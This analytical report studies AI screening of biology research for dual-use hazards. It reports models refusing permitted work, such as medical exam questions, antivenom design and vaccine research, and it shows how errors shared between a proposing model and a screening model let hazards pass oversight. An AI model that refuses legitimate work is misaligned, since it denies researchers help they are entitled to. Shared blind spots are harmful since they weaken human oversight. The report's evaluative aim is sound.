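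Only a later review can help when the information doesn't exist at the start. Something has to trigger that review, such as an unexpected result or a change to the plan, and the work has to pause long enough for someone to do it. The pause may be hard to arrange when a model designs the next round of experiments as soon as the last one ends. A second review of the mousepox project in January 1998 could have considered the experiment on vaccinated mice before anyone ran it, though it couldn't have undone what the team had learned from the first ten mice.

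## What does a second model flag without need?

A screening model is most likely to raise a false alarm when harmless work resembles dangerous work. Counting false alarms requires a reliable judgment of whether each flagged document is harmless. A recent screen of more than 50,000 biology papers shows that flags mean little without those judgments.

### 52,713 preprints and 232 flags

Sharma and colleagues screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter looked for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms taken from American and international oversight lists, and kept 2,361 papers (4.5%). GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five, which the team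 devised, covered technical detail that might help someone misuse a dangerous agent. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. If the mean score on any criterion reached 3, the screen flagged the paper.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, so it cleared about three-quarters of those the keyword filter had kept. It flagged 142 under the pandemic criteria, 114 under the DURC criteria and 53 under the technical-detail criteria, with some overlap. If the other 1,361 papers are similar, the whole screen would flag about 550 papers, or 1% of the original set.

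Nobody knows how many of the 232 flags were justified, because there was no large-scale check by human experts. The team says it does not consider the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent, but this doesn't establish that the flags were false positives. It also says the scores "reflect algorithmic consensus, not definitive risk judgments". A paper's legitimate purpose doesn't show that its flag was wrong either, because dual-use research has a legitimate purpose by definition.

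The rubric measures how strong the evidence is that a paper fits a category, not how bad the consequences could be. A score of 3, for example, means clear indirect evidence or partial direct evidence. One criterion asks only whether the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic. A study that just counts cases of such a disease could score 5 on it, and one high score is enough for a flag. Acting on the worst score makes sense for hazards, but it gives a harmless paper 17 chances to be flagged, one for each criterion.

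One flagged preprint is about a bat coronavirus and the risk that such viruses spill over into people. It averaged more than 3 on three criteria: the range of hosts, the tissues the virus infects, and pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues call its goal legitimate but say it discloses technical detail. A peer-reviewed journal has since published the work. One reviewer might pass it because the virus already exists in nature, while another might want a specialist to see it because knowing how an animal virus infects human cells could help an attacker as well as a health agency. Whether the flag was a mistake depends partly on what happens next. A ten-minute review by a virologist seems reasonable, but automatic rejection would not be.

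### How stable the flags are

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave the same papers very different scores. The average across all 17 criteria was 1.162 from GPT-4.1 and 0.19 from GPT-OSS 120B, so a threshold of 3 is much stricter with GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-4.1's average is also puzzling, because the paper reports elsewhere that most of that model's scores were zero and that very few papers reached even 1 on any given criterion, which should have produced a much lower average.

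Agreement across GPT-4.1's three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, so no criterion met the usual standard of 0.80. The least consistent were two of the team's own criteria, one on routes to obtaining dangerous agents and one on details relevant to weapons. A paper close to the threshold could therefore be flagged in one set of runs and pass in the next.

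It is hard to tell which criteria are reliable because their names change within the paper. Criterion D5 is aerosol transmission in the definitions and the main figure, but enhanced virulence in the table of alphas. D7 is environmental persistence in one place and "novel platform" in the other. The same table lists GPT-OSS as having ten criteria above a looser standard of 0.67, though only five of the values shown reach it. Sharma and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, and these look like errors that a later version would correct. For now, the count of 232 is best treated as one model's output at one setting.

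### What the two control sets show

The team also scored two sets of papers that it expected to be harmless. The average score was 0.020 for 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had discarded, and 0.001 for 500 random papers from arXiv, a server used mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science.

The bioRxiv result suggests that the keyword filter discards few papers that the model would flag. This is useful because the filter costs almost nothing to run and removed more than 95% of the papers before the language model read any. But some discarded papers could have scored high despite the low average. A mean of 0.020 over 17 criteria and 500 papers adds up to 170 points, enough for more than 50 papers to score 3 on one criterion. Even if none of the 500 did, the true share of such papers could be as high as 0.6%, or about 300 of the 50,352 discarded. And if an abstract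 leaves the hazard out, both the filter and the model will miss it.

The control sets are too easy to be a good test of false alarms. A paper on galaxies contains nothing relevant to a biosecurity rubric, and the discarded biology papers had none of the listed terms. A harder control would use papers that contain the terms but that experts have judged harmless.

### Harmless work that looks dangerous

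History and policy papers are the simplest cases. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a historical study of disease that contains the word "anthrax". The keyword filter would keep the study, and the language model should then score it low. A paper about biosecurity rules is also likely to match the filter, because some of the filter's terms come from those rules. Disease surveillance has a similar problem, since a weekly outbreak report has to name the pathogen. A language model that accounts for how a term is used should be able to clear most of these.

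Vaccine research and other defensive work are harder to clear, because even the laboratory work can resemble that of a harmful project. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. It also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom. If a screen flagged both projects, its only mistake would be overestimating how much the laboratory work adds to anyone's ability to do harm.

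Another example is a legitimate antivenom research task in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, in which an agent designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) that bind to a snake toxin, as an antivenom developer might. The word "toxin" could be enough to trigger a refusal. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes three false alarms from a biosecurity classifier, all for proteins with a medical or basic-research use and an alarming origin. One is used in research on preventing blood clots, one kills bacteria, and one comes from a disease-causing bacterium and helps scientists study inflammation. The classifier's misses followed the opposite pattern, so moving its threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

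Chemistry has similar cases. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the smell of various compounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether a nerve agent has a detectable odour. Opus 4.5 had answered the question. The answer matters to people who design protective equipment or assess exposure.

### What AI developers' filters block

AI companies screen a huge number of biology requests that users send to their models. These requests aren't research proposals, but many of the users are scientists planning experiments.

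In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that diverted most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. The company said it could no longer be sure that this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and its models had become better at practical science. It accepted more false positives to release the model sooner. Across all subjects, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most sessions presumably have nothing to do with biology, so the figure is a poor guide to what a biologist would experience.

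*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals from outside Anthropic, before the company narrowed the filter. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in a standard medical exam, 20.0% of questions about published biomedical abstracts, and 99.4% of the cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the items in any of the text tests.

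The refusals depended more on subject than on risk. Questions from the basic science part of the medical exam made up 92.3% of those Fable refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. In the rare-disease test, the model refused nearly all cases from a collection consisting largely of inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only about half of those from a collection in which autoimmune diseases in adults were common. (The paper attributes these rates to its original prompt, but they add up to the total for a second run with plainer wording.) Of three cases of the same inherited disorder, the model answered two and refused one, and it is hard to think of a biosecurity reason for any of these differences.

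The researchers sent their questions through the programming interface, where a flag leads to a refusal unless the developer turns on a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, the older model answers flagged questions instead, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains. An ordinary user would therefore have received a reply to most of these questions, though from a weaker model.

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In August it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained the classifier. By Anthropic's own measurements, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health questions, coursework and clinical tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, Fable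 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

Both reductions depend on what Anthropic counts as an error. The classifier is supposed to stop requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, whoever asks, because the company considers these fields dual-use. When it diverts a vaccine researcher's virology question, Anthropic doesn't count a false positive, although the researcher might well. The company says that the narrower filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content and that the November safeguards are as robust as before, but it gives no detection rate for biology alongside either reduction.

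### Detection and false alarms together

Some independent tests report both rates. *SciHazard*, the benchmark of simulated scientific misuse, includes harmless and harmful queries, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* contains 61 tasks from published research and 46 that conceal a hazard.

| Test | System | Hazardous requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciHazard* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% |
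| *SciHazard* | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| *SciHazard* | DeerFlow agent with Qwen3.5-35B | 52.5% | 88.3% |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | 16 combinations of model and software | 1% to 62% | 7% to 74% |

A system that refused at random would have the same rate in both columns. DeepSeek-R1 is very close to that, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does worse. Suppose a laboratory used Sonnet's rates to screen the 10,000 proposals from the earlier base-rate example, of which 50 are hazardous. It would flag 27 hazardous proposals and about 7,440 harmless ones. Only 0.4% of the flagged proposals would be hazardous, compared with 0.9% of the proposals it passed, so a reviewer with limited time would do better to ignore the flags and read the other pile. (GPT-5.4 did better in this respect, with 26% of harmless queries refused.)

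In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, nearly every system refused published research more often than concealed hazards, and the gap widened with the laboratory safety level of the task, up to the third of four levels. Systems that refused more of one also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the systems differ mainly in how readily they react to alarming words, and much less in how well they recognise danger. A laboratory that switched to a stricter model would probably catch more hazards and stop more ordinary work in about the same proportion.

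The unnecessary flags are mostly refusals to do a task. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 only had to decide whether to accept the legitimate tasks. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of them, and the model itself rejected another 20%, about a third of those that reached it. When asked to do the legitimate tasks, the model itself had declined only 4%. Asking for a verdict seems to have made the model much more likely to reject harmless work, while its detection of concealed hazards improved only slightly.

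A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts, in sets of three that kept the task the same and varied only the risk. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The test also included 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three of the models failed to refuse them.

### Access for vetted researchers

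Developers have responded to complaints partly by checking who the user is. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers selected institutions a less restricted service. A vetted virologist can then ask questions that the filter would block for other users.

In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. It has since built a larger scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations can apply through the program to use Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable but has looser biology safeguards.

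OpenAI has separate routes for biologists who use its general models and those who use GPT-Rosalind, its family of life sciences models. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reading literature and planning experiments, while Research is for frontier biology and needs a further review. An authorised member of the organisation verifies the organisation and describes the intended research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can start.

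The drawback is that access depends on the institution. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States, so laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an academic complains that ordinary biomedical research meets blanket refusals and that scientists in Brazil and other countries could lose out to selected institutions. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist who answered a Nigerian government call for Lassa fever vaccines reports that safeguards hindered the work. These individual accounts can't show how common the problem is, but the people they describe are doing defensive work on diseases that matter most where they live.

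Vetting applicants would help a proposal screen catch only deliberate misuse by the applicant. The Australian mousepox team would have passed any reasonable check of its identity and intentions, and its experiment would have had the same result.

Even deliberate concealment can be hard to interpret. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests from life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Some had tried to hide the purpose of their work. In one reported case, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify a virus. Anthropic presented its findings as possible weapons research, but a Reuters story carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* says they "met some skepticism". This is a rare public example of an AI company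 stopping a real proposal, but without an independent expert verdict it can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm.

### What false alarms cost

The best-measured drawback of unnecessary flags is lost answers. On the medical exam, Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 got 96.6% of the questions it answered right, but only 79.7% of the whole exam. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions it lost, so in most cases the filter was withholding the answer to an easy question.

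How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens to the flagged work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that without an overcautious filter Anthropic would not have released Fable at all, and everyone would have had the older model all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a fair defence of a filter with a fallback, but a proposal screen usually has none, so a flagged project waits.

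Nobody seems to have measured how long that wait lasts. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-Rosalind describe each step of an application but not how long approval takes. A laboratory could easily measure the wait for a proposal screen by recording when the model raises each flag and when a reviewer clears it.

Reviewers may also stop reading flags carefully, because approving every flagged proposal in the base-rate example would be right more than 95% of the time. This risk is plausible, but apparently no one has measured it for research proposals. A laboratory could test for it by slipping a few proposals with known hazards into the flagged set and checking whether reviewers catch fewer of them over time.

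The hardest harm to see is research that nobody proposes. A scientist who expects a flag may choose another subject, move to a model with weaker safeguards, or describe the project in blander terms, which would make real hazards harder to find. So far the evidence consists of complaints. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and one of the people behind *BioSecBench-Refusal*, told LatchBio that his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 was "one of frustration", but this doesn't show that scientists are giving up on research. A funder could test whether they are by comparing the number of proposals on flagged subjects before and after it introduced a screen, with subjects that the screen rarely flags as a control.

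## Do the two models make the same mistakes?

A screening model adds protection only where it catches a hazard that the proposing model missed, and language models tend to miss the same things. Researchers have measured this overlap mostly on exam questions and comparisons between two answers, and apparently never on hazardous research proposals.

### How much a second check adds

Take two screens that each miss 40% of hazards, like the keyword safeguard with its middle word list. If their misses are independent, both screens miss 16% of hazards (0.4 × 0.4). *Correlated errors*, which are mistakes that two reviewers tend to make on the same proposals, raise that share. If each screen has a miss rate of *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

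Joint miss rate = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The *p*² is what chance alone would produce, and the rest is the excess from shared mistakes. (If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance, and multiplying it by the correlation gives the covariance, which is the excess.) For 50 hazardous proposals, the formula gives:

| Correlation of misses | Both screens miss | Hazards missed, out of 50 | Share of one screen's misses that the other catches |
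|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 8 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 12 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 15 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% | 20 | 0% |

The last column matters most when a proposing model checks its own work. Suppose it generates 50 hazardous ideas, flags 30 as dangerous and drops them. The other 20 go to the screening model, which caught 60% of hazards in its developer's tests, so the developer might expect it to catch 12. At a correlation of 0.6 it catches about 5, because the proposing model has already removed most of the hazards that the screening model is good at detecting.

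Correlated errors also weaken better screens. If two screens each miss 5% of hazards and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25% of hazards. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss 3.1%, about twelve times as many.

Two models can also miss the same hazards because some hazards are harder to catch, even if the models' training has nothing in common. Suppose each screen catches 95% of obvious hazards and 30% of subtle ones, as in the earlier example, and hazards are split evenly between the two kinds. Even if the screens' misses are independent within each kind, the correlation between their misses across all hazards is 0.45. Choosing a second model with different training wouldn't remove this part of the correlation unless that model was better at catching subtle hazards.

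### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

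These rates can't go straight into the formula because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong and don't measure how often that happens. A screen also has only two possible answers, flag or pass, so two screens that are both wrong about a proposal always agree. The rates do show that models share misconceptions, since models that were guessing would spread their wrong answers more evenly.

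More capable models seem to share more misconceptions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance between accurate models. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions increased the overlap only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

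Newer work measures the correlation that the formula needs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a general test, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Five small open-weight models had correlations of 0.20 and 0.29 on the same two tests. The safety pairs are the nearest thing to hazard judgements in this literature, so 0.6 is a reasonable value to try in the formula, though choosing between two answers is still some way from reading a proposal. (Three of Google's Gemini models were barely more correlated than the small models on the safety pairs, but they weren't more accurate on them either.)

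The effect of a shared developer is less consistent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on judging the logical relation between two sentences, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 models that checked product labels for online shops.

| Study | Error correlation, same developer or family | Error correlation, different ones |
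|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, general test | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*SynthAVE* shows the largest difference, perhaps because some of its judges seem to differ only in their prompts. In Kohli's test, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points in the larger set of models and by 2 in the smaller one. So a shared developer probably makes models' errors a little more alike, but two strong models from rival companies can have errors as similar as those of two models from the same company.

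Models may share more of their errors when they forecast, and deciding whether research counts as DURC takes a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The size of this gap is uncertain because the range for people comes from an older study, and because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

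### Three models score 153 malicious proposals

*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used the same three models to write malicious research proposals and to judge them. GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one proposal from each of 51 papers on language technology. Each model then scored all 153 proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility of misuse and technical soundness. The overall score is the average across the three criteria, and a higher score means a more dangerous proposal.

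| Judge | GPT-4.1's proposals | Grok-3's proposals | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

The judges agreed most closely on harmfulness. Gemini scored feasibility lower than the other two judges did, and GPT-4.1 scored soundness higher. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet reliably judge malicious proposals and that human evaluation is essential.

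The gaps between judges could certainly matter in practice. Suppose a screen flagged every proposal with an overall score of at least 3.5. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 would flag all 153, since neither gave any proposal less than 3.67. Gemini would pass at least half of Grok-3's proposals, because its median score for them was 3.33. A laboratory that changed models without changing its threshold could lose much of its protection without noticing. (GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS differed in a similar way on the bioRxiv preprints.)

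But a consistent gap between the two models' scores is fairly easy to fix by giving each model its own threshold. A hazard screen shouldn't average scores across criteria anyway, and if it used only the harmfulness scores, it would rely on the ones the models agreed on most.

The test included no harmless proposals and no human ratings, so it can't show whether that agreement reflects good judgement. The models may have identified real danger, or they may give a high score to anything that sounds sinister. The scores also don't show which judge was right when they differed. The best evidence of an actual mistake comes from one proposal that didn't name its dataset. Grok-3 and Gemini detected the omission, but GPT-4.1 marked the dataset as present. The study therefore gives good reason not to assume that model judges are reliable, but it doesn't establish that they are unreliable at identifying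 harm.

The average scores give little evidence that the models favour their own proposals, though Hashemi and colleagues also see signs of this. Gemini and GPT-4.1 both gave Gemini's proposals the highest scores, and Grok-3 scored them almost level with its own, so Gemini may simply have written the most dangerous proposals. Higher scores mean greater danger, so a model that favoured its own proposals would rate them as more dangerous, which is the safer error for a screen.

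### Do models prefer what models write?

There is better evidence of favouritism in quality scores. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated an academic conference with 100 human-written papers and model-written papers on the same topics. A DeepSeek model reviewed them all and accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. In matched pairs, it preferred the model-written paper 66% of the time and the human-written one 26% of the time.

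This could mean that the model-written papers were better, but human annotators who compared 15 pairs chose the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the model-written one in 33%. However, the team had picked the pairs with the largest gaps in the model's scores, where any bias would look worst. The model-written papers also contained predicted results instead of real ones, because running the experiments would have taken too long.

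A separate test in *LLM-REVal* is more convincing. A model reworded human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. Rewording 40% of the text raised their average score from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance threshold of 6, so the reviewer was giving higher scores for style. The preference for model-written papers also appeared with reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5.

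Not all newer models are generous reviewers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of 12 models with those of human reviewers on 898 conference papers. Llama 3.3 rated papers from one conference an average of 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers did, on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter than the human reviewers at two of the three conferences. The study didn't test whether the models preferred model-written text, so a model that is strict overall could still have that preference.

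A bias in quality scores may not carry over to hazard scores, and if it does, the direction is unclear. Fluent, confident prose might make a plan seem careful and lower its hazard score, or make it seem more workable and raise its score on a rubric like Hashemi and colleagues'. More worryingly, *LLM-REVal* also found that human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts used more words about risk, bias or attacks, while model-written papers tended to score higher. If hazard screening worked the same way, a scientist who frankly discussed the dangers of her project could fare worse than a model that described the same dangers. A developer could test for this by having a model reword a set of proposals without changing the experiments, then checking whether the hazard scores changed.

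A shared blind spot seems more likely than style to affect hazard judgements. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without outside information. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. A judge has no basis for marking down a mistake it would make itself, so if a proposing model wrongly describes a step as safe, a screening model with the same misconception will not object.

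### What could make the errors differ

The correlations suggest that choosing a screening model from a different developer brings a modest gain at best. Pairing a strong model with a much weaker one could reduce shared errors more. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. Based on the test's averages, two frontier models that are each wrong on 11% of items, with an error correlation of 0.44, are both wrong on about 5.5%. A frontier model and a small model that is wrong on 34% of items are both wrong on about 4.8%. (With unequal error rates, the formula uses the product of the two rates and the geometric mean of their variances.) The pair with the small model therefore has slightly fewer shared errors, even though the small model makes three times as many mistakes as a frontier model. But the small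 model would also raise many more false alarms, and it may be too weak in virology to be useful on a virology proposal.

A laboratory could add more models and let them vote. The number of independent votes that *n* equally correlated judges are worth is roughly:

Effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that above 2.6. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge, although its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

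Majority voting is a strange rule for hazard screening because it lets several models overrule the one that noticed something. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Someone taking a law exam can't tell which model to believe, but a hazard screen doesn't have to, because it can flag a proposal if any model objects and let a person decide.

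That rule produces more false alarms. In the earlier example with 9,950 harmless proposals, one screen with a false positive rate of 0.067 raised about 667. Two such screens would raise about 1,290 if their false alarms were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, the total would fall to about 915, because the two screens would often flag the same harmless proposals.

Rewording the prompt does very little to stop models from making the same mistakes. When Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine judges, their effective votes went from 2.18 to 2.17. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues found on their general test that judges given different styles of prompt were just as correlated as judges given the same style. But in these tests every prompt asked essentially the same question.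 Giving one model a rubric about who could misuse the results, and another a rubric about what happens if the intended effect is stronger than planned, would make them look for different things. This might reduce shared misses more than rewording does, but it needs testing.

The remaining option is to send a proposal to a person whenever the models disagree. Disagreement is a useful signal because the majority is wrong more often when the judges split. In Kohli's main dataset, it was wrong on 37% of the items that split the nine judges and on 9% of those where they all agreed. But a person who reads only the disagreements never sees the unanimous errors, and that 9% would be only about 0.02% if the judges erred independently. If two models each miss 40% of 50 hazardous proposals, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they both catch 25, disagree on about 10, and both miss the other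 15. If their misses were independent, the person would see 24 of the hazardous proposals and only 8 would get past both models.

A laboratory could estimate the correlation for its own pair of models by running both on the same 100 proposals with known hazards. If each model misses 40 proposals, including 30 that both miss, the correlation is (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.58. Some of the 100 should be hazardous proposals that the proposing model wrote and then approved, since those are the ones the screening model will have to catch.

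## How do human reviewers screen research, and how reliable are they?

If two AI models pass a hazardous proposal, human reviewers are the next people who can stop it. Universities, funders and journals already run several kinds of review, but most are meant to check for something other than dual-use risk. A proposal can therefore receive every approval it needs without anyone considering who might misuse the results.

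### Who reviews what

| Reviewer | Main question | When |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board (IRB) | Could the study harm its participants? | Before work with people begins |
| Institutional biosafety committee | Can this laboratory handle the material safely? | Before laboratory work, and after accidents |
| Dual-use committee | Could the work or its results do serious harm? | Before funding, then at intervals |
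| Funder | Is the science good, and does it break a funding rule? | Before the award |
| Journal or conference | Is the paper sound, and is it safe to publish? | After the work |

An institutional review board (IRB) weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Under the American rule (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2) in the health department's version, with the same wording elsewhere), an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is a change in public policy, so the aim was presumably to stop boards from blocking studies whose findings they might dislike. But misuse is also a long-range effect of applying knowledge, so an IRB's approval is not evidence that a study's dual-use risk is either low or high.

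SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee on human research protections, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also try to minimise risks to living people whom the research is likely to expose to harm, even if they don't meet the legal definition of a participant. This would cover a participant's family if the study might infect them, but it is much harder to apply to a stranger harmed years later because somebody misused the published paper.

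Biosafety committees look at which organisms a team will handle, at what level of containment and with what precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) currently requires institutions it supports to have these committees if they work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which mostly means genetic modification. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), a draft policy would extend the committees' work to toxins, natural pathogens that infect people, and prions, which are misfolded proteins that can cause disease. The comment period on the draft closed in October.

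NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the notice that accompanied the draft, calls biosafety committees, IRBs and animal care committees the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. None of them focuses mainly on misuse, although some universities add dual-use review to the biosafety committee's duties, as the University of Utah did under the 2024 federal policy.

Funders read every application but discuss only some. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, NIH's panels currently discuss only about 30 to 35% of applications. Those in the middle third can still be funded, so a project may win a grant without its reviewers ever discussing it. These panels judge scientific merit, but discussion also gives a reviewer a chance to raise a concern that the others missed.

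NIH has also tried to keep AI-written proposals out. Since September 2025 it has not counted applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas, and it accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. Proposals from a system such as Co-Scientist should therefore reach NIH only after a person has adopted the idea and written it up. By then, a reviewer may be unable to tell that it came from a model.

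### How the American rules changed

The rules on dual-use research have changed twice in little more than two years. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces them to papers published in 2012 on making a dangerous pathogen more transmissible. Several separate policies followed. The U.S. government's 2024 policy, the source of the DURC definition used so far in this report, combined them and sorted research into two categories. Institutions and funding agencies oversaw the first, which corresponds roughly to DURC. Research in the second category, which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, could also need review by a federal department.

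That policy took effect in May 2025, the same week that an executive order began the process of replacing it. The order focused on *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which it defined as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end its support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest until a new policy was in place.

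The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. DURC is no longer the category that decides what the government will fund. The policy instead bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, now defined by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, or changing which species it infects. The research must seek or achieve one of these outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of it, and the consequences for society must be potentially serious. A second class, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, can receive money only after an independent review has established that it doesn't belong in the first. (The policy also restricts research abroad, partly according to the country and the people involved.)

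Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new policy as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of the research. A virus no longer has to be on a list, which closes the gap that would have let the Australian mousepox work through. Reviewers still have to forecast what an experiment would produce, because the 2024 test of what experts would expect is almost unchanged. Those who disagreed about such forecasts under the old definition could still disagree under the new one.

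RAND had two recent federal policies in mind when it proposed clearer criteria for experts and AI systems in September. One was very probably the July policy, and the other was plausibly the May 2025 order.

The policy describes how the review should work, but much of the new system doesn't exist yet, so there is no record of how well it works. Funding agencies had until November 17, a period of 120 days, to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review panels. In late November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist and listed no NIH guidance. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all work identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research stays paused until the agency has set its own requirements.

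### One proposal, step by step

In an invented example, a university team wants to know why a livestock vaccine works poorly against newer strains of a virus. The team proposes to alter the virus and see which versions the vaccine fails to stop.

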